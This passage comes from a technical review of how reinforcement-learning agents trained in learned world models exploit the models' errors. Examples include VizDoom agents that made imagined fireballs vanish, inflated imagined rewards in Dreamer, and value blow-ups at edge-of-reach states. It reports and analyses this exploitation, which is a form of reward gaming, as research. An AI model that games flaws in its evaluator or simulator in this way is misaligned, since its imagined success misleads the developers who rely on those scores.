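An agent can then look about 11 steps ahead, which corresponds to a discount of about 0.91. It can earn at most 11, so the guarantee rules out reversals larger than an eleventh of the maximum. With ε = 1 the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ, so a horizon ten times as long needs a model roughly a hundred times as accurate. At Dreamer's discount of 0.997, δ would have to be about 0.000009.

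No better formula in ε and δ is possible, because a two-state example reaches the limit. In the environment, one action always keeps the agent in a rewarding state, and the other drops it into a trap with probability δ. The model swaps the effects of the two actions. With δ = 0.01 and a horizon of 11, the reliable action earns 11 and the risky one earns 10, so the reversal is exactly 1.

Most cases are milder. The paper computed the largest reversal for several models of a three-state environment at γ = 0.9, among policies that use the same action probabilities in every state:

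| Relation to the environment | Model error δ | Largest reversal | Largest the formula allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 |
| Exploitable | 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |
| Exploitable | 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |

The least accurate of these models was much less misleading than the model with δ = 0.64. In the safe-or-risky example, with δ = 0.15, the largest reversal among stationary policies is 1.43, and the formula gives an upper bound of 5.74.

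### Errors that leave the best choice unchanged

The true risk of death in the example is 0.2, and the agent should play safe. It does so whenever the modelled risk is above 0.111. Overstating the risk by any amount therefore does no harm, but understating it by 0.09 changes the agent's choice. Overstating is harmless here only because the safe action is the better one.

Whether an error can change the choice depends on its size and on the margin between the options. *When Better Gets Worse* (2026), which studies agents that choose among updates to themselves, proves that the best candidate still ranks first if its lead is more than twice the largest evaluation error. In the worst case, the best candidate's score is too low by the largest error and the runner-up's is too high by the same amount. The safe action leads by 1.43, so errors of up to 0.71 in each return cannot change the choice.

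*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts the model's error about each policy separately. If one policy beats another in the model by more than the sum of the two errors, it also beats it in the environment. In the example, this rule certifies the safe action for any modelled risk above 0.148. Between 0.111 and 0.148 the choice is still right, but the rule can't certify it because it allows for errors in the harmful direction. Failure to certify a choice is therefore not evidence that the model misleads.

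Zhu and colleagues also prove that the size of the transition error does not by itself determine whether a model misleads. When two actions have nearly equal values, an arbitrarily small error can reverse their ranking. A model can also put all its probability on the wrong next states and still give every policy its exact value, if the wrong states have the same values as the right ones.

A model that ranks the actions correctly can still make the choice between them harder. *An Irreducible Quantum Advantage in Aligning World Models with Reality* (2026) points out that an agent often estimates the value of actions from noisy rollouts. If the model shrinks the difference in value between two actions, the agent needs more rollouts to tell them apart. With a modelled risk of 0.12, the safe action is better by only 0.19 in the model, compared with 1.43 in the environment. If the noise per rollout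 stayed the same, the agent would need about 55 times as many rollouts to detect the smaller difference.

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) show in *Not All Errors Matter* that a planner's success can depend heavily on which parts of the state its model gets wrong. Their agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on an 8 × 8 grid. Six of the twelve state components were relevant to the task (such as the positions of the agent and the key) and six were not (such as a wandering distractor). They added noise to the true dynamics, split between relevant and irrelevant components in varying proportions, and ran the same planner with each model. Two of the models had total errors within 1% of each other. The agent reached the goal in 97% of episodes when using the one with all its added noise on irrelevant components, and in 37% when using the other.

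Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error on the relevant components. The experiment's design favours this result, because the planner used only the relevant components and scored the states at the end of its search with their exact optimal values. The planner also rounded positions to whole cells, so noise of less than about half a cell had little effect, while larger noise made it fail increasingly often.

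Which errors are harmless depends on the task. In a second version of the grid, a previously irrelevant colour determined which of two goals was correct and which was a hazard. The ranking of the models reversed, though their total errors had not changed. A world model that works well for one reward function may therefore fail for another in the same environment.

### Training a model to preserve values

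A designer can train a model to be accurate only where accuracy affects value. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) made this idea precise in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Given a policy and an estimate of the values, an update applies the recursion for values once to every state. Two models are value equivalent for a chosen set of policies and set of value estimates if they produce the same update for every pairing of a policy and an estimate from those sets.

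Many wrong models qualify when the sets of policies and value estimates are small. Each added policy or value estimate can rule some out, and eventually only the true model remains. In a finite environment, this takes as many suitably chosen policies as there are actions, and as many value estimates as there are states.

The choice of sets matters most when the model is too small to represent the whole environment. Maximum likelihood then gives the best compromise over all transitions, which can fail to be value-equivalent even when the model class contains a value-equivalent model. Grimm and colleagues tested this by limiting the capacity of models in three small tasks, with data from random actions. Models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies than maximum-likelihood models, especially when capacity was tightly limited.

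A weaker requirement is enough for finding the best policy. In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) require only that each policy have the same value function in the model as in the environment. Many models can meet this condition for every policy. These models all rank policies correctly, so a policy that is optimal in any of them is also optimal in the environment. One such model of a four-room grid let the agent move diagonally, which the environment did not allow, but the errors cancelled out and every policy still had its true value.

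The result also holds if the model is right only about deterministic policies, but it must be right about all of them. Any policy left out might be the only optimal one, and if the model underestimates its value, a planner using the model would choose a different policy. A designer who doesn't know the best policy in advance therefore can't safely leave out any deterministic policy.

### What MuZero's model learns

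MuZero, which plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, comes close to this approach. During training, its model runs for several steps along recorded actions. At each step, the training loss compares the predicted reward with the recorded one, the predicted value with the rewards of the next few steps plus a later value estimate, and the predicted policy with how often MuZero's search tried each action.

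Grimm and colleagues proved that, for a simplified form of this loss and assuming that value errors are smooth, a low loss implies a small value error for the policy that collects the data. Their guarantee of optimal planning requires accurate values for all deterministic policies. They tried to narrow this gap by adding value targets for stored past policies, which slightly improved performance on 57 Atari games.

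He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how closely trained MuZero models achieve value equivalence. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, then compared the rewards each model predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards the environment gave. For the agent's own policy, the predictions were accurate over short horizons but got worse over longer ones, even within the horizon used in training. The errors were also larger for action sequences that the agent was unlikely to take. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were very inaccurate when used to evaluate the same agent's later, better policies.

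This last finding matters for improvement, because an agent cannot find a better policy by planning if its model doesn't assign that policy a high value. He and colleagues replaced the learned value estimates in MuZero's search with random rollouts, to isolate the model's contribution. They then removed the policy prior, a network that steers the search towards actions the agent already favours. Without the prior, search with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, although search with the true model worked. With the prior, planning gave a limited improvement over the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. They conclude that the prior also keeps the search where the model is accurate. MuZero can therefore perform well with a model that would mislead a less restricted search.

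In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) also found that the model became less accurate over longer simulations in two board games and three Atari games, but they report that planning corrected for the errors and MuZero still played well.

Part of the shortfall may come from the loss. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, studied a family of losses, including MuZero's, for models that sample their next state. Such a loss compares the value of one sampled prediction with the value of one recorded outcome. On average, this adds the variance of the model's predicted values to the error that training is meant to reduce. Training can therefore produce a model with too little randomness instead of the correct one, even with plenty of data. This effect explains Jiang's example of the false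 intermediate state B.

Voelcker and colleagues correct the model's loss by drawing at least two predictions and subtracting their estimated variance. MuZero also trains its value function with this loss, and there the correction makes the values right only on average over the predicted states. They therefore recommend a separate standard loss for the value function. They also prove that a deterministic model can reproduce the expected value one step ahead in a random environment, which helps explain why MuZero's model works as well as it does.

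### Models of what one agent can experience

A model can also be simple and correct because it covers only one agent's behaviour. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model that predicts observations for any sequence of actions from one that covers only the sequences a given agent can produce. In the restricted model, an action the agent would never take leads to a sink, a state with no exit that marks the action sequence as unsupported.

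Their example has a hidden bit, 0 or 1, and two actions. "Reset" sets the bit at random and "hold" leaves it unchanged. After each action the agent sees a noisy reading of the bit. If each reading is right 80% of the time, a reading of 1 after a reset means the bit is 1 with probability 80%. A second reading of 1 after a hold raises this to 94%, and a third raises it to 98.5%. An agent could hold forever, and each further reading could produce a new probability, so a full model needs infinitely many states. But this agent holds at most twice before it resets. A model of the agent and environment together then needs only five states, and the restricted environment model needs six, including the sink.

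Baltieri and colleagues prove that this relation is general. The joint model of agent and environment always determines the restricted environment model, which has at most one more state than the joint model. An agent's world model can therefore be small and predict everything the agent will encounter, yet contain no information about what would happen if the agent acted differently.

Such a model is enough for predicting or evaluating the current policy, but not for improving it. In the example, it couldn't be used to tell whether holding a third time would be better. A mathematical sink at least marks where the model lacks coverage, whereas an ordinary neural network gives some prediction even for an unsupported action, and an optimiser can't distinguish that prediction from one for a supported action. This fits what He and colleagues observed in MuZero, whose models were most accurate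 for the policy that had collected the data.

### Whether training finds the reversal

Nearly every wrong model is exploitable, but many wrong models still lead to the right choice. This is possible because a model is exploitable if it misranks even one pair of policies in the policy set, while the real return of the final policy depends on the model's errors about two particular policies, the one that training chose and the best one available, as Lobel and Parr's decomposition of the loss showed. For example, the model with a risk of 0.12 misranks the two policies that change over time, but an agent that fully optimises its return in that model still plays safe.

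A model can be exploitable and still useful at every step of training. A misranked pair exists nearby as soon as the real and imagined gradients point in different directions. The theorem guarantees some angle between them but sets no lower limit on its size. An agent that follows the imagined gradient in small steps loses real return only where that angle exceeds 90 degrees. At 60 degrees, a small step still brings half the real improvement of a step of the same length along the real gradient.

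This is less reassuring than it sounds, because an optimiser tends to select policies that the model overrates, as the ten risky actions in the first section showed, rather than sampling pairs of policies at random. The angle between the gradients can also grow during training, as the policy moves away from the data and the model's errors increase.

A developer could try to certify each policy change in advance. Zhu and colleagues prove that real return cannot fall if the agent departs from a trusted reference policy only where the predicted advantage exceeds a bound on the model's error. With known rewards of at most 1 and a model that misplaces up to 1% of the probability per step, their basic bound requires a predicted advantage of more than 0.9 at the start of a 10-step task. At the start of a 100-step task, it requires more than 99, although the agent can earn at most 100. For long tasks,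 this bound would therefore block almost every change, including most of the good ones. A developer usually has to test a particular agent in the environment to find out whether it has been misled, since the model supplies only the imagined return.

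## Agents trained in the model and tested in the real environment

In the best-known early experiment of this kind, Ha and Schmidhuber trained policies entirely in a world model of the shooting game VizDoom, then tested them in the real game.

### The VizDoom experiment

In the task, monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs, and the agent dodges by moving left or right. It earns one point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100 steps, or about a minute. The task counts as solved if the agent survives an average of more than 750 steps over 100 consecutive games.

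Ha and Schmidhuber trained the world model on recordings of random play, without giving it the game's rules. The policy was a linear function with 1,088 parameters that mapped the latent state and the model's memory to an action. They trained the policy with an evolutionary algorithm, which tried many variants in the model and shifted towards those that survived longest.

In early runs, some agents moved in ways that kept the imagined monsters from ever firing. If a fireball began to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving, which is impossible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the policy could read the model's memory, which is like giving a player access to the internal state of the game engine. Evolutionary training could therefore produce movements that pushed this memory into states that favored the agent.

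Their remedy was to make the model more random. For each step the model predicts a mixture of several bell-shaped distributions, called modes, which can represent separate events such as a monster firing or holding fire. A setting called the temperature controls how often the model samples unlikely outcomes. At 1 it samples from the distribution it learned, and near 0 it almost always picks the likeliest mode. They trained agents at five temperatures:

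| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the imagined monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. This is an example of mode collapse, because the model had learned that monsters fire, but sampling never reached the mode in which they do. As a hypothetical example, if a monster fires on 2% of frames at a temperature of 1, the usual formula raises the odds of 2 to 98 to the power of 1/temperature. Over 2,100 frames, this gives about 42 shots at a temperature of 1, about one at 0.5, and practically none at 0.1.

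The agent had to find the vanishing-fireball fault and steer into it, but mode collapse at a temperature of 0.10 gives every policy a nearly perfect imagined score, so evolution has nothing to select for. The resulting agent plays about as well as a random one. Its score is 17 steps lower, a small difference compared with the variation between games.

Adding noise to the model helped because monsters fired more often, so the agent had to learn to dodge. The fireballs also moved less predictably, which makes exploits that depend on one exact response from the model unreliable but affects a policy of staying well away from fireballs less. With too much noise, the agent learned less. At a noise setting of 1.30 it only just solved the task, though its scores varied less from game to game.

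The imagined scores were highest at a temperature of 0.10, which gave the worst agent in the real game, so they would have been a poor guide to the best temperature. Ha and Schmidhuber treat the temperature as a setting to tune, and finding the best value required playing the real game. The racing game in the same paper doesn't provide similar evidence, because they trained that policy in the real game and used the world model only to supply its inputs.

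### Why wrong predictions can do little harm

The agent trained at 1.15 solved the task even though its model was inaccurate in many ways, partly because prediction errors stop compounding once the agent is deployed. In the real game, the program compresses the actual frame at every step, passes the result to the policy and updates the memory with it. Each new frame therefore corrects the last prediction, though it cannot undo biases the policy has already learned in the model.

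Many errors also don't affect the choice of action. The VizDoom model couldn't track the number of monsters, but an agent can dodge if it knows where the nearest fireballs are going. Value equivalence formalizes this idea.

A model can also be harder than the environment, as at a temperature of 1.15, where the agent did better in the game than in the model. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, the conference version of their paper, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) explain the successful transfer by saying that an agent that survives in a noisy, uncertain world can thrive in a cleaner one. But noise helps only if it makes the task harder in a relevant way; random changes to wall colour, for example, would not have taught the agent to dodge.

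Agents that plan have a further protection because they can replan after every real observation. At each step, the planner in *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) runs the policy in the model to get five candidate action sequences and adjusts each one slightly to raise its predicted return. It then carries out the first action of the best sequence and replans from the next observation.

Spieler and Behnke combined this planner with Dreamer and compared predicted with actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, in which the agent must swing up a two-part pendulum. The differences were small over three training runs with ten test episodes each. Spieler and Behnke suggest that the differences were small probably because the agent plans only a short way ahead, and that replanning may also compensate for errors. They did not vary the horizon or the replanning in this measurement to test either explanation.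 The same version of the agent averaged only 147 out of a possible 1,000 points. The small gap therefore shows that the model accurately predicted the returns of a weak policy, and a stronger policy might have visited states where the model was less accurate.

Their other results show that planning with a learned model doesn't always help. They took policies from an existing agent, BMPC, and ran them with and without the new planner. Both versions received a real observation at every step, so the difference came from the planning. Planning raised the average return on all eight simulated humanoid tasks, but it lowered the average success rate on eight robot-arm tasks from 83% to 79%.

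### Changes in appearance

Real observations help only if the agent can interpret them. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a shared software platform for world models. In one task, Push-T, an agent must push a T-shaped block into a target position. It plans in a latent space by searching for actions whose predicted outcome resembles an image of the goal.

They first asked whether prediction error explains which plans fail. For two models, they ran 256 trajectories in each of four increasingly unfamiliar settings, from expert recordings used in training to random behaviour with altered colours, shapes and sizes. Errors grew as the settings became less familiar. But within each setting, the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped, so a developer could not have used them to predict which plans would work.

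They then changed one visual feature at a time. The table gives the percentage of successful plans for three world models:

| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20.0 |
| Colour of agent | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Colour of block | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| Colour of background | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Size of agent | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Size of block | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Shape of agent | 26 | 52 | 18 |
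| Shape of block | 12 | 14 | 8 |

Changing the background colour cut the success rate of LeWorldModel and PLDM from about 51% to 6%. The block moves the same way on any background, so the problem must start with how the models encode the image. DINO-WM, whose image encoder was pretrained on other data, lost little when the agent or block changed colour, but its success rate was lower to begin with. Even without changes, all three models did much worse here than in the platform's standard Push-T test, where LeWorldModel succeeded in 94% of cases, PLDM in 78% and DINO-WM in 92%.

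Maes and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs, rather than the size of the prediction error, are the main cause of failed plans. Prediction error may also be only weakly linked to failed plans because it averages over the whole latent state, including parts that don't affect the task, as total error did in the key-and-door grid.

### Agents that keep returning to the environment

Hafner and colleagues report that the 2025 version of Dreamer learned more than 150 tasks with a single configuration and outperformed specialised methods. This shows that policies trained on imagined rollouts can do well in many environments. The test differs from the VizDoom one because Dreamer keeps returning to the environment while it trains, so new experience can correct the model. Its value function also learns from real trajectories, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026).

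This correction can require a lot of real experience. In Minecraft, Dreamer needs around nine days of continuous play to find a diamond, Hafner told Scientific American (2025), while expert players take 20 to 30 minutes. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* introduced its successor, Dreamer 4, which learned long Minecraft tasks from recorded data instead. According to the paper's project page, Dreamer 4's reward model accurately recognised success even in imagined scenes, though an offline agent cannot check this in the game.

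TD-MPC2, another agent that plans with a learned model, performed poorly when it could not collect new data. Maes and colleagues trained it on fixed recordings of an expert, and it succeeded in 12% of attempts at Push-T and 4% at a cube task. A method that learned to imitate the expert reached 75% and 84%. They suspect that TD-MPC2 chose actions unlike those in the recordings and that its predictions for those actions were wrong. When Spieler and Behnke let TD-MPC2 gather its own data, it averaged 657 out of 1,000 on eight control tasks. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison only suggests that access to the environment explains the gap.

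### Long training with a fixed model

In *Neural Motion Simulator Pushing the Limit of World Models in Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a world model of robot motion, MoSim, on random actions. They then used standard learning algorithms to train agents in MoSim with no further real data. On three tasks, these agents scored nearly as well as agents trained in the real simulator.

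On a fourth task, Cheetah-Run, where a simulated two-legged animal must run fast, the score stopped improving at about 100 and sometimes fell afterwards. Hao and colleagues give two reasons. First, the model's predictions stayed stable for only about 100 steps, but their learning algorithm needed episodes of at least 500 steps to master the task, even in the true simulator. The simpler task of reaching a target needed only 30 steps. Second, the policy moved away from the random actions on which the model was trained, until the model could no longer generalise to its behaviour.

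Another experiment points to the second reason. Hao and colleagues used the fixed model to predict only one step at a time, which left little room for errors to compound. Training went well at first and then collapsed. When they updated the model with new data every 100 real steps, the agent outperformed Dreamer on this task within 500,000 steps.

A smaller amount of real data prevented the decline, but the agent didn't solve the task. With 1,000 real steps collected for every 5,000 imagined ones and rollouts started from recorded states, the score settled at around 100. A penalty for visiting unfamiliar states also prevented the decline.

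Whether the decline was model exploitation is less clear. The paper calls the falling quantity "training reward" and doesn't plainly state whether it came from the model or the simulator. If it came from the model, imagined return was falling, which doesn't fit exploitation. The experiment is good evidence that policy shift can ruin training in a fixed model, but weaker evidence that the agent learned to exploit the model's errors.

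### Imagined rewards that the agent never earns

Khassanov (2026), in *When the World Model Lies*, measured the gap directly. The study trained DreamerV3, the 2025 version of Dreamer, on AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze. The reward was sparse, so the agent almost never received any. The table gives averages over five training runs:

| Steps in the environment | Imagined reward | Reward in stored experience |
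|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| 200,000 | 0.40 | 0.008 |
| 300,000 | 0.80 | 0.012 |
| 400,000 | 1.20 | 0.018 |
| 500,000 | 1.50 | 0.030 |

The imagined reward was 50 times the reward in the stored experience both after 100,000 steps and at the end of training, so later training widened the gap but barely changed the ratio. Some of the gap could reflect improvement in the policy, because stored experience comes partly from older policies. But the final policy's return in the environment was below 0.05, so it had not learned to get the reward the model predicted.

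When Khassanov used a dense version of the task, which gives the agent much more frequent reward, the gap stayed below 0.05. This suggests the model overestimated because its training data contained too few rewards. The measurement doesn't show which part of the model was wrong. The reward predictor may have predicted high rewards for ordinary places in the maze, or the dynamics may have let the imagined robot reach the goal too easily.

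The study calls the gap exploitation, but real performance did not fall. The reward in stored experience rose slightly from near zero, though it remained very low. These averages therefore show a growing overestimate but no reversed ranking.

Khassanov also proposes an early warning sign of the gap. Dreamer predicts each latent state before it receives the next observation and then revises the prediction. The size of this revision, measured as a KL divergence, fell from 1.00 to 0.15 during training. The fall preceded the growth of the gap by about 50,000 steps, with a correlation of −0.91. However, one quantity fell steadily while the other rose, and any two such curves correlate strongly. Even with no time lag, the published averages have a correlation of −0.86. Showing that the sign is useful would require testing it on runs where no gap develops. Khassanov predicts that three remedies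 together would reduce the gap by a factor of about 14, but this figure comes from a calculation, not from training runs.

A world model can also overestimate success when its training data contains too few failures. *GroundedDream* (2026) compared several versions of a robot policy in world models and in a simulator, starting from the same conditions. Two of the world models systematically overestimated success, especially for the weaker versions, which made good and bad policies look more alike. According to the paper, a model trained mainly on successful demonstrations can still predict success too often when a policy departs from them.

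### A collapse that the model did not reveal

*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) reports a clearer case of exploitation. It uses a game in which two teams of five heroes fight, destroying towers on the way to the enemy's base. Kieto trained the policy only on imagined episodes of 1,400 steps, compared with 16 in Dreamer, and then tested it in the real game against the opponent supplied with the game.

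The first policies won no real games. Longer episodes and a reward for winning raised the win rate to a few percent. The model predicted too many experience points, and halving the reward for them produced the largest single gain. With that and some other changes to the reward, the policy won 34% of its real games when playing from one side of the map.

Further training then made the agent worse. In two runs, it repeatedly rose to about 30 wins in 60 real games, then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. Measured inside the model, the agent meanwhile appeared to improve steadily. Kieto checked five quantities measured during imagined play, including reward and deaths, and none correlated with real wins more strongly than 0.37 in either direction. The decline was easy to see in the real game, where kills and deaths fell along with wins. The agent was learning to avoid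 fights because the model gave too much reward for safe play and the reward function penalised deaths.

Kieto stopped the collapse by removing the death penalty and holding the policy close to the best one found in real games, while the world model kept learning from the policy's latest games. The final policy won 70.2% of 600 held-out real games from the favourable side of the map and none from the other side. When the supplied opponent played itself, it won every game from the favourable side and none from the other, so the trained policy was still the weaker player. The main training loop ran only once in its final form and used about 46,000 real games, mostly to choose between policies.

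The final policy's play reflected which events the model predicted accurately. The model predicted about the right number of falling towers, and the policy destroyed about ten per game, against six for the opponent. But the model produced only 17% as many stuns (attacks that briefly paralyse an enemy) as the real game, and the policy used a stun before only 7% of its kills, against 26% for the opponent. Heroes in the model also died less than half as often as in the real game, and the policy took risks that led to 3.3 deaths for every kill.

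As in VizDoom, the agent could succeed without the details the model got wrong, because a player can win this game by attacking towers. Kieto presents the link between the model's errors and the policy's style as an inference, since the study did not test whether the policy would use stuns if the model simulated them better. An earlier policy, trained before the model learned from the agent's own games, played in much the same way.

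## Experiments that replace the learned model with the true one

When a policy does well in a learned world model but badly in the environment, the fault may lie in the model or elsewhere in the system. To test whether the model's errors matter, an experimenter can replace the model with the environment's own dynamics and rewards, change nothing else, and train the agent again. If the agent now succeeds, its earlier failure depended on the model's errors. If it still fails, some other fault is enough to cause failure.

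The experiment needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state, so nobody can run it on a physical robot. Even for the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (*Stealing That Free Lunch*, 2024) first had to modify the simulator's reset procedure.

Replacing the learned model with the true one can also change more than the experimenter intends. It usually replaces both the transitions and the rewards, so if the problem disappears, the experiment doesn't show which of them was wrong. It also disables any part of the algorithm that responds to the model's uncertainty, because a perfect model has none.

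### Better dynamics, worse policies

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the learned model with the true dynamics in offline learning. The methods it studied train an ensemble of models on recorded data and run short rollouts, often of one to five steps, from recorded states. They lower the imagined reward wherever the ensemble is uncertain, to keep the policy away from the model's errors. If those errors were the only problem, using the true dynamics should have made the penalty unnecessary and produced a policy at least as good.

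The table gives scores for three simulated robots, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The "medium" recordings come from a moderately good policy, and the "mixed" recordings were collected while such a policy was being trained. The "medium-expert" recordings combine the medium ones with an expert's runs.

| Recordings | Learned model with penalty | True dynamics |
|---|---|---|
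| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |

The average score fell from 96.7 to 38.5. The drop was smallest on HalfCheetah, though the paper reports the same score and spread for two of the HalfCheetah datasets under the true dynamics, which may be a copying error.

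Switching to the true dynamics hurt the agents because it removed the uncertainty penalty, which is zero when the model has no uncertainty. Sims and colleagues also ran the learned model without a penalty on the Walker2d medium-expert data, and that agent failed too, with value estimates that grew past 10¹⁰. The penalty had therefore been preventing a failure that can happen even when the model makes no errors.

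The learned-model scores come from MOBILE, which Sims and colleagues treat as the strongest penalty method. They argue that the true-dynamics scores apply to every such method, because without penalties all of them reduce to the same procedure. This seems too broad for MOReL, one of the methods they list. The fault they identified comes from short rollouts, but MOReL supports rollouts of up to 500 steps, according to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026).

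### States at the edge of reach

Their explanation concerns the value function, and it works as follows:

1. The agent starts from a recorded state, takes k steps in the model and stops.
2. Training stores each step as a state, an action, a reward and a next state. Bootstrapping then updates the value estimate for the state, with the estimate for the next state in its target.
3. Some states come up only at the end of a rollout. They appear in the stored steps as next states but never as states to act from, so their estimates serve as targets and never receive an update.
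4. The policy prefers actions with high estimates. It therefore picks out the untrained values that happen to be too high, and further updates carry them back to earlier states.

For deterministic dynamics, Sims and colleagues call a state edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it from the starting states in exactly k steps, but no policy can reach it in fewer. With random dynamics, almost any state may have a tiny probability of being reached earlier, so they require only that this probability be below a small threshold. More k-step rollouts don't help, because they end before the agent can try an action from such a state. In ordinary online learning, the agent would continue from that state and learn its value.

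A small invented example shows the effect. States 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on lie in a row, and the agent moves left or right. Moving left in state 0 leaves the agent there and earns a reward of 1, while every other move earns nothing. The discount is 0.9, so the best policy always moves left. The recordings contain states 0 and 1, and rollouts last two steps. The agent can reach state 2 in one step from state 1, so it can also act there. It can reach state 3 only on the second step, which makes state 3 edge-of-reach. Suppose the value function's initial estimate for state 3 is 20.

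| State | True value of the best policy | Value after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 14.58 |
| 1 | 9 | 16.2 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 18 |
| 3 | 7.29 | 20 (never updated) |

The value of moving right from state 2 becomes 0.9 × 20 = 18, which exceeds the true value of moving left. The same calculation gives 16.2 for state 1 and 14.58 for state 0. The trained agent moves right in every state and earns nothing, although its model is perfect and it could have earned 10.

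Any estimate below 9 for state 3 would have been harmless, because the agent would still have moved left. Most untrained values may be harmless for the same reason. But a robot's state space can have a great many edge-of-reach states, and the policy can go wrong by finding just one with a high estimate.

The estimates in the table settle because the 20 never changes. In a neural network, raising the estimate for state 2 can also raise the one for state 3, which then raises the target for state 2 again. If the network always put state 3 at 1.2 times state 2, each round would multiply both estimates by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, and after a hundred rounds they would be about 2,200 times as large. Discounting reduces errors only slightly over a short rollout. Sims and colleagues prove that an error at the last state shrinks by a factor of γ for each step it passes back, so at γ = 0.99, 96% of it remains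 four steps earlier.

Offline methods without a world model have a closely related problem, in that they don't train the values of actions missing from the recorded data. A world model lets the agent try those actions, but when rollouts are cut short, the values of unfamiliar states are left untrained instead.

### Tests of the explanation

Exploding value estimates could also come from a model that predicts huge rewards. At γ = 0.99, a constant reward adds up to 100 times its size, so values of 10¹⁰ would need rewards of about 10⁸ per step. Sims and colleagues found that on three datasets, agents without a penalty collected average rewards of 4.89, 2.37 and 3.96 in the learned model, while the true rewards averaged 5.01, 2.44 and 3.96.

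This rules out inflated rewards as the cause. It is weaker evidence about wrong transitions, because a transition can lead to a state that has an ordinary reward and a badly wrong value. The runs with true dynamics show that agents can fail without wrong transitions, but wrong transitions may still have contributed to the failures with a learned model.

A more direct test used a toy world in which the agent moves around a plane and the model is exact. Rollouts started inside a small square and stopped after 10 steps of a 30-step episode. The agent improved for about 25 rounds of training. The policy then began to steer it toward states and actions it had never tried. After about 160 rounds, the agent was reaching edge-of-reach states and its performance collapsed. The final policy steered it toward an arbitrary edge-of-reach state, regardless of reward.

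Sims and colleagues then repeated the training with value patching: they supplied the correct values at the edge-of-reach states and left all other estimates to training. The agent now learned the task, although the patch changed the values of only 0.4% of states over training. This is the strongest evidence for their explanation because the patch changed only the suspected cause. They knew the correct values because this world was simple, and they could not run the same test on the robot tasks.

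The Walker2d experiments also included models of intermediate quality, made by mixing the learned model's predictions with the true ones or with those of a random model. MOPO, an earlier penalty method, failed as the mixture approached the true dynamics, even after the strength of its penalty was retuned. This makes it less likely that the collapse happens only because the uncertainty is exactly zero.

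If penalties had accidentally guarded against edge-of-reach states, they should be larger there. Sims and colleagues compared MOPO's penalty with the disagreement among several value functions, which tends to be high at states where those functions were not trained. The correlations were 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets. Both probably rise with distance from the recorded data, so the penalty would tend to be higher at edge-of-reach states but match them only loosely.

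### Taking the lowest of several value estimates

Their remedy, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), trains several value functions and uses the lowest of their estimates as the target:

target = reward + γ × (lowest estimate for the next state and the policy's action there)

At a state that training updates often, the value functions have learned similar estimates, so taking the lowest one changes little. At an edge-of-reach state, their estimates are largely arbitrary. If three of them estimate the value of state 3 in the example as 20, 11 and 4, the target uses 4, and the agent keeps moving left. An extra term in the training loss keeps the value functions from becoming too similar. RAVL used ten value functions on every dataset except one, which needed thirty.

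With the true dynamics, RAVL averaged 96.0 on the nine datasets in the table above, while the older methods averaged 38.5. RAVL averaged 93.8 with the learned model, only about two points lower. However, Sims and colleagues tuned the weight of RAVL's extra term separately for each dataset, and again for the true dynamics. The penalty methods had nothing comparable to tune with the true dynamics, because the uncertainty is zero and the penalty is therefore zero at any weight.

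With learned models, RAVL averaged 77 and MOBILE 80 across the full benchmark of twelve datasets. EDAC, which also takes the lowest of several estimates but has no world model, averaged 76. RAVL therefore shows that explicit penalties for model error aren't needed on these tasks, but using a model raised its average only slightly, mostly because of HalfCheetah.

Sims and colleagues acknowledge that the learned models for these benchmarks are very accurate over short rollouts, which lets the edge-of-reach problem dominate. In other tasks it may occur alongside model error, and they leave open how to balance the two. Their results on tasks with camera images hint that both problems occur there. When they added RAVL to an offline version of Dreamer, it did better if they also kept the uncertainty penalty. The average score rose only from 35.5 to 37.6, with large variation between runs.

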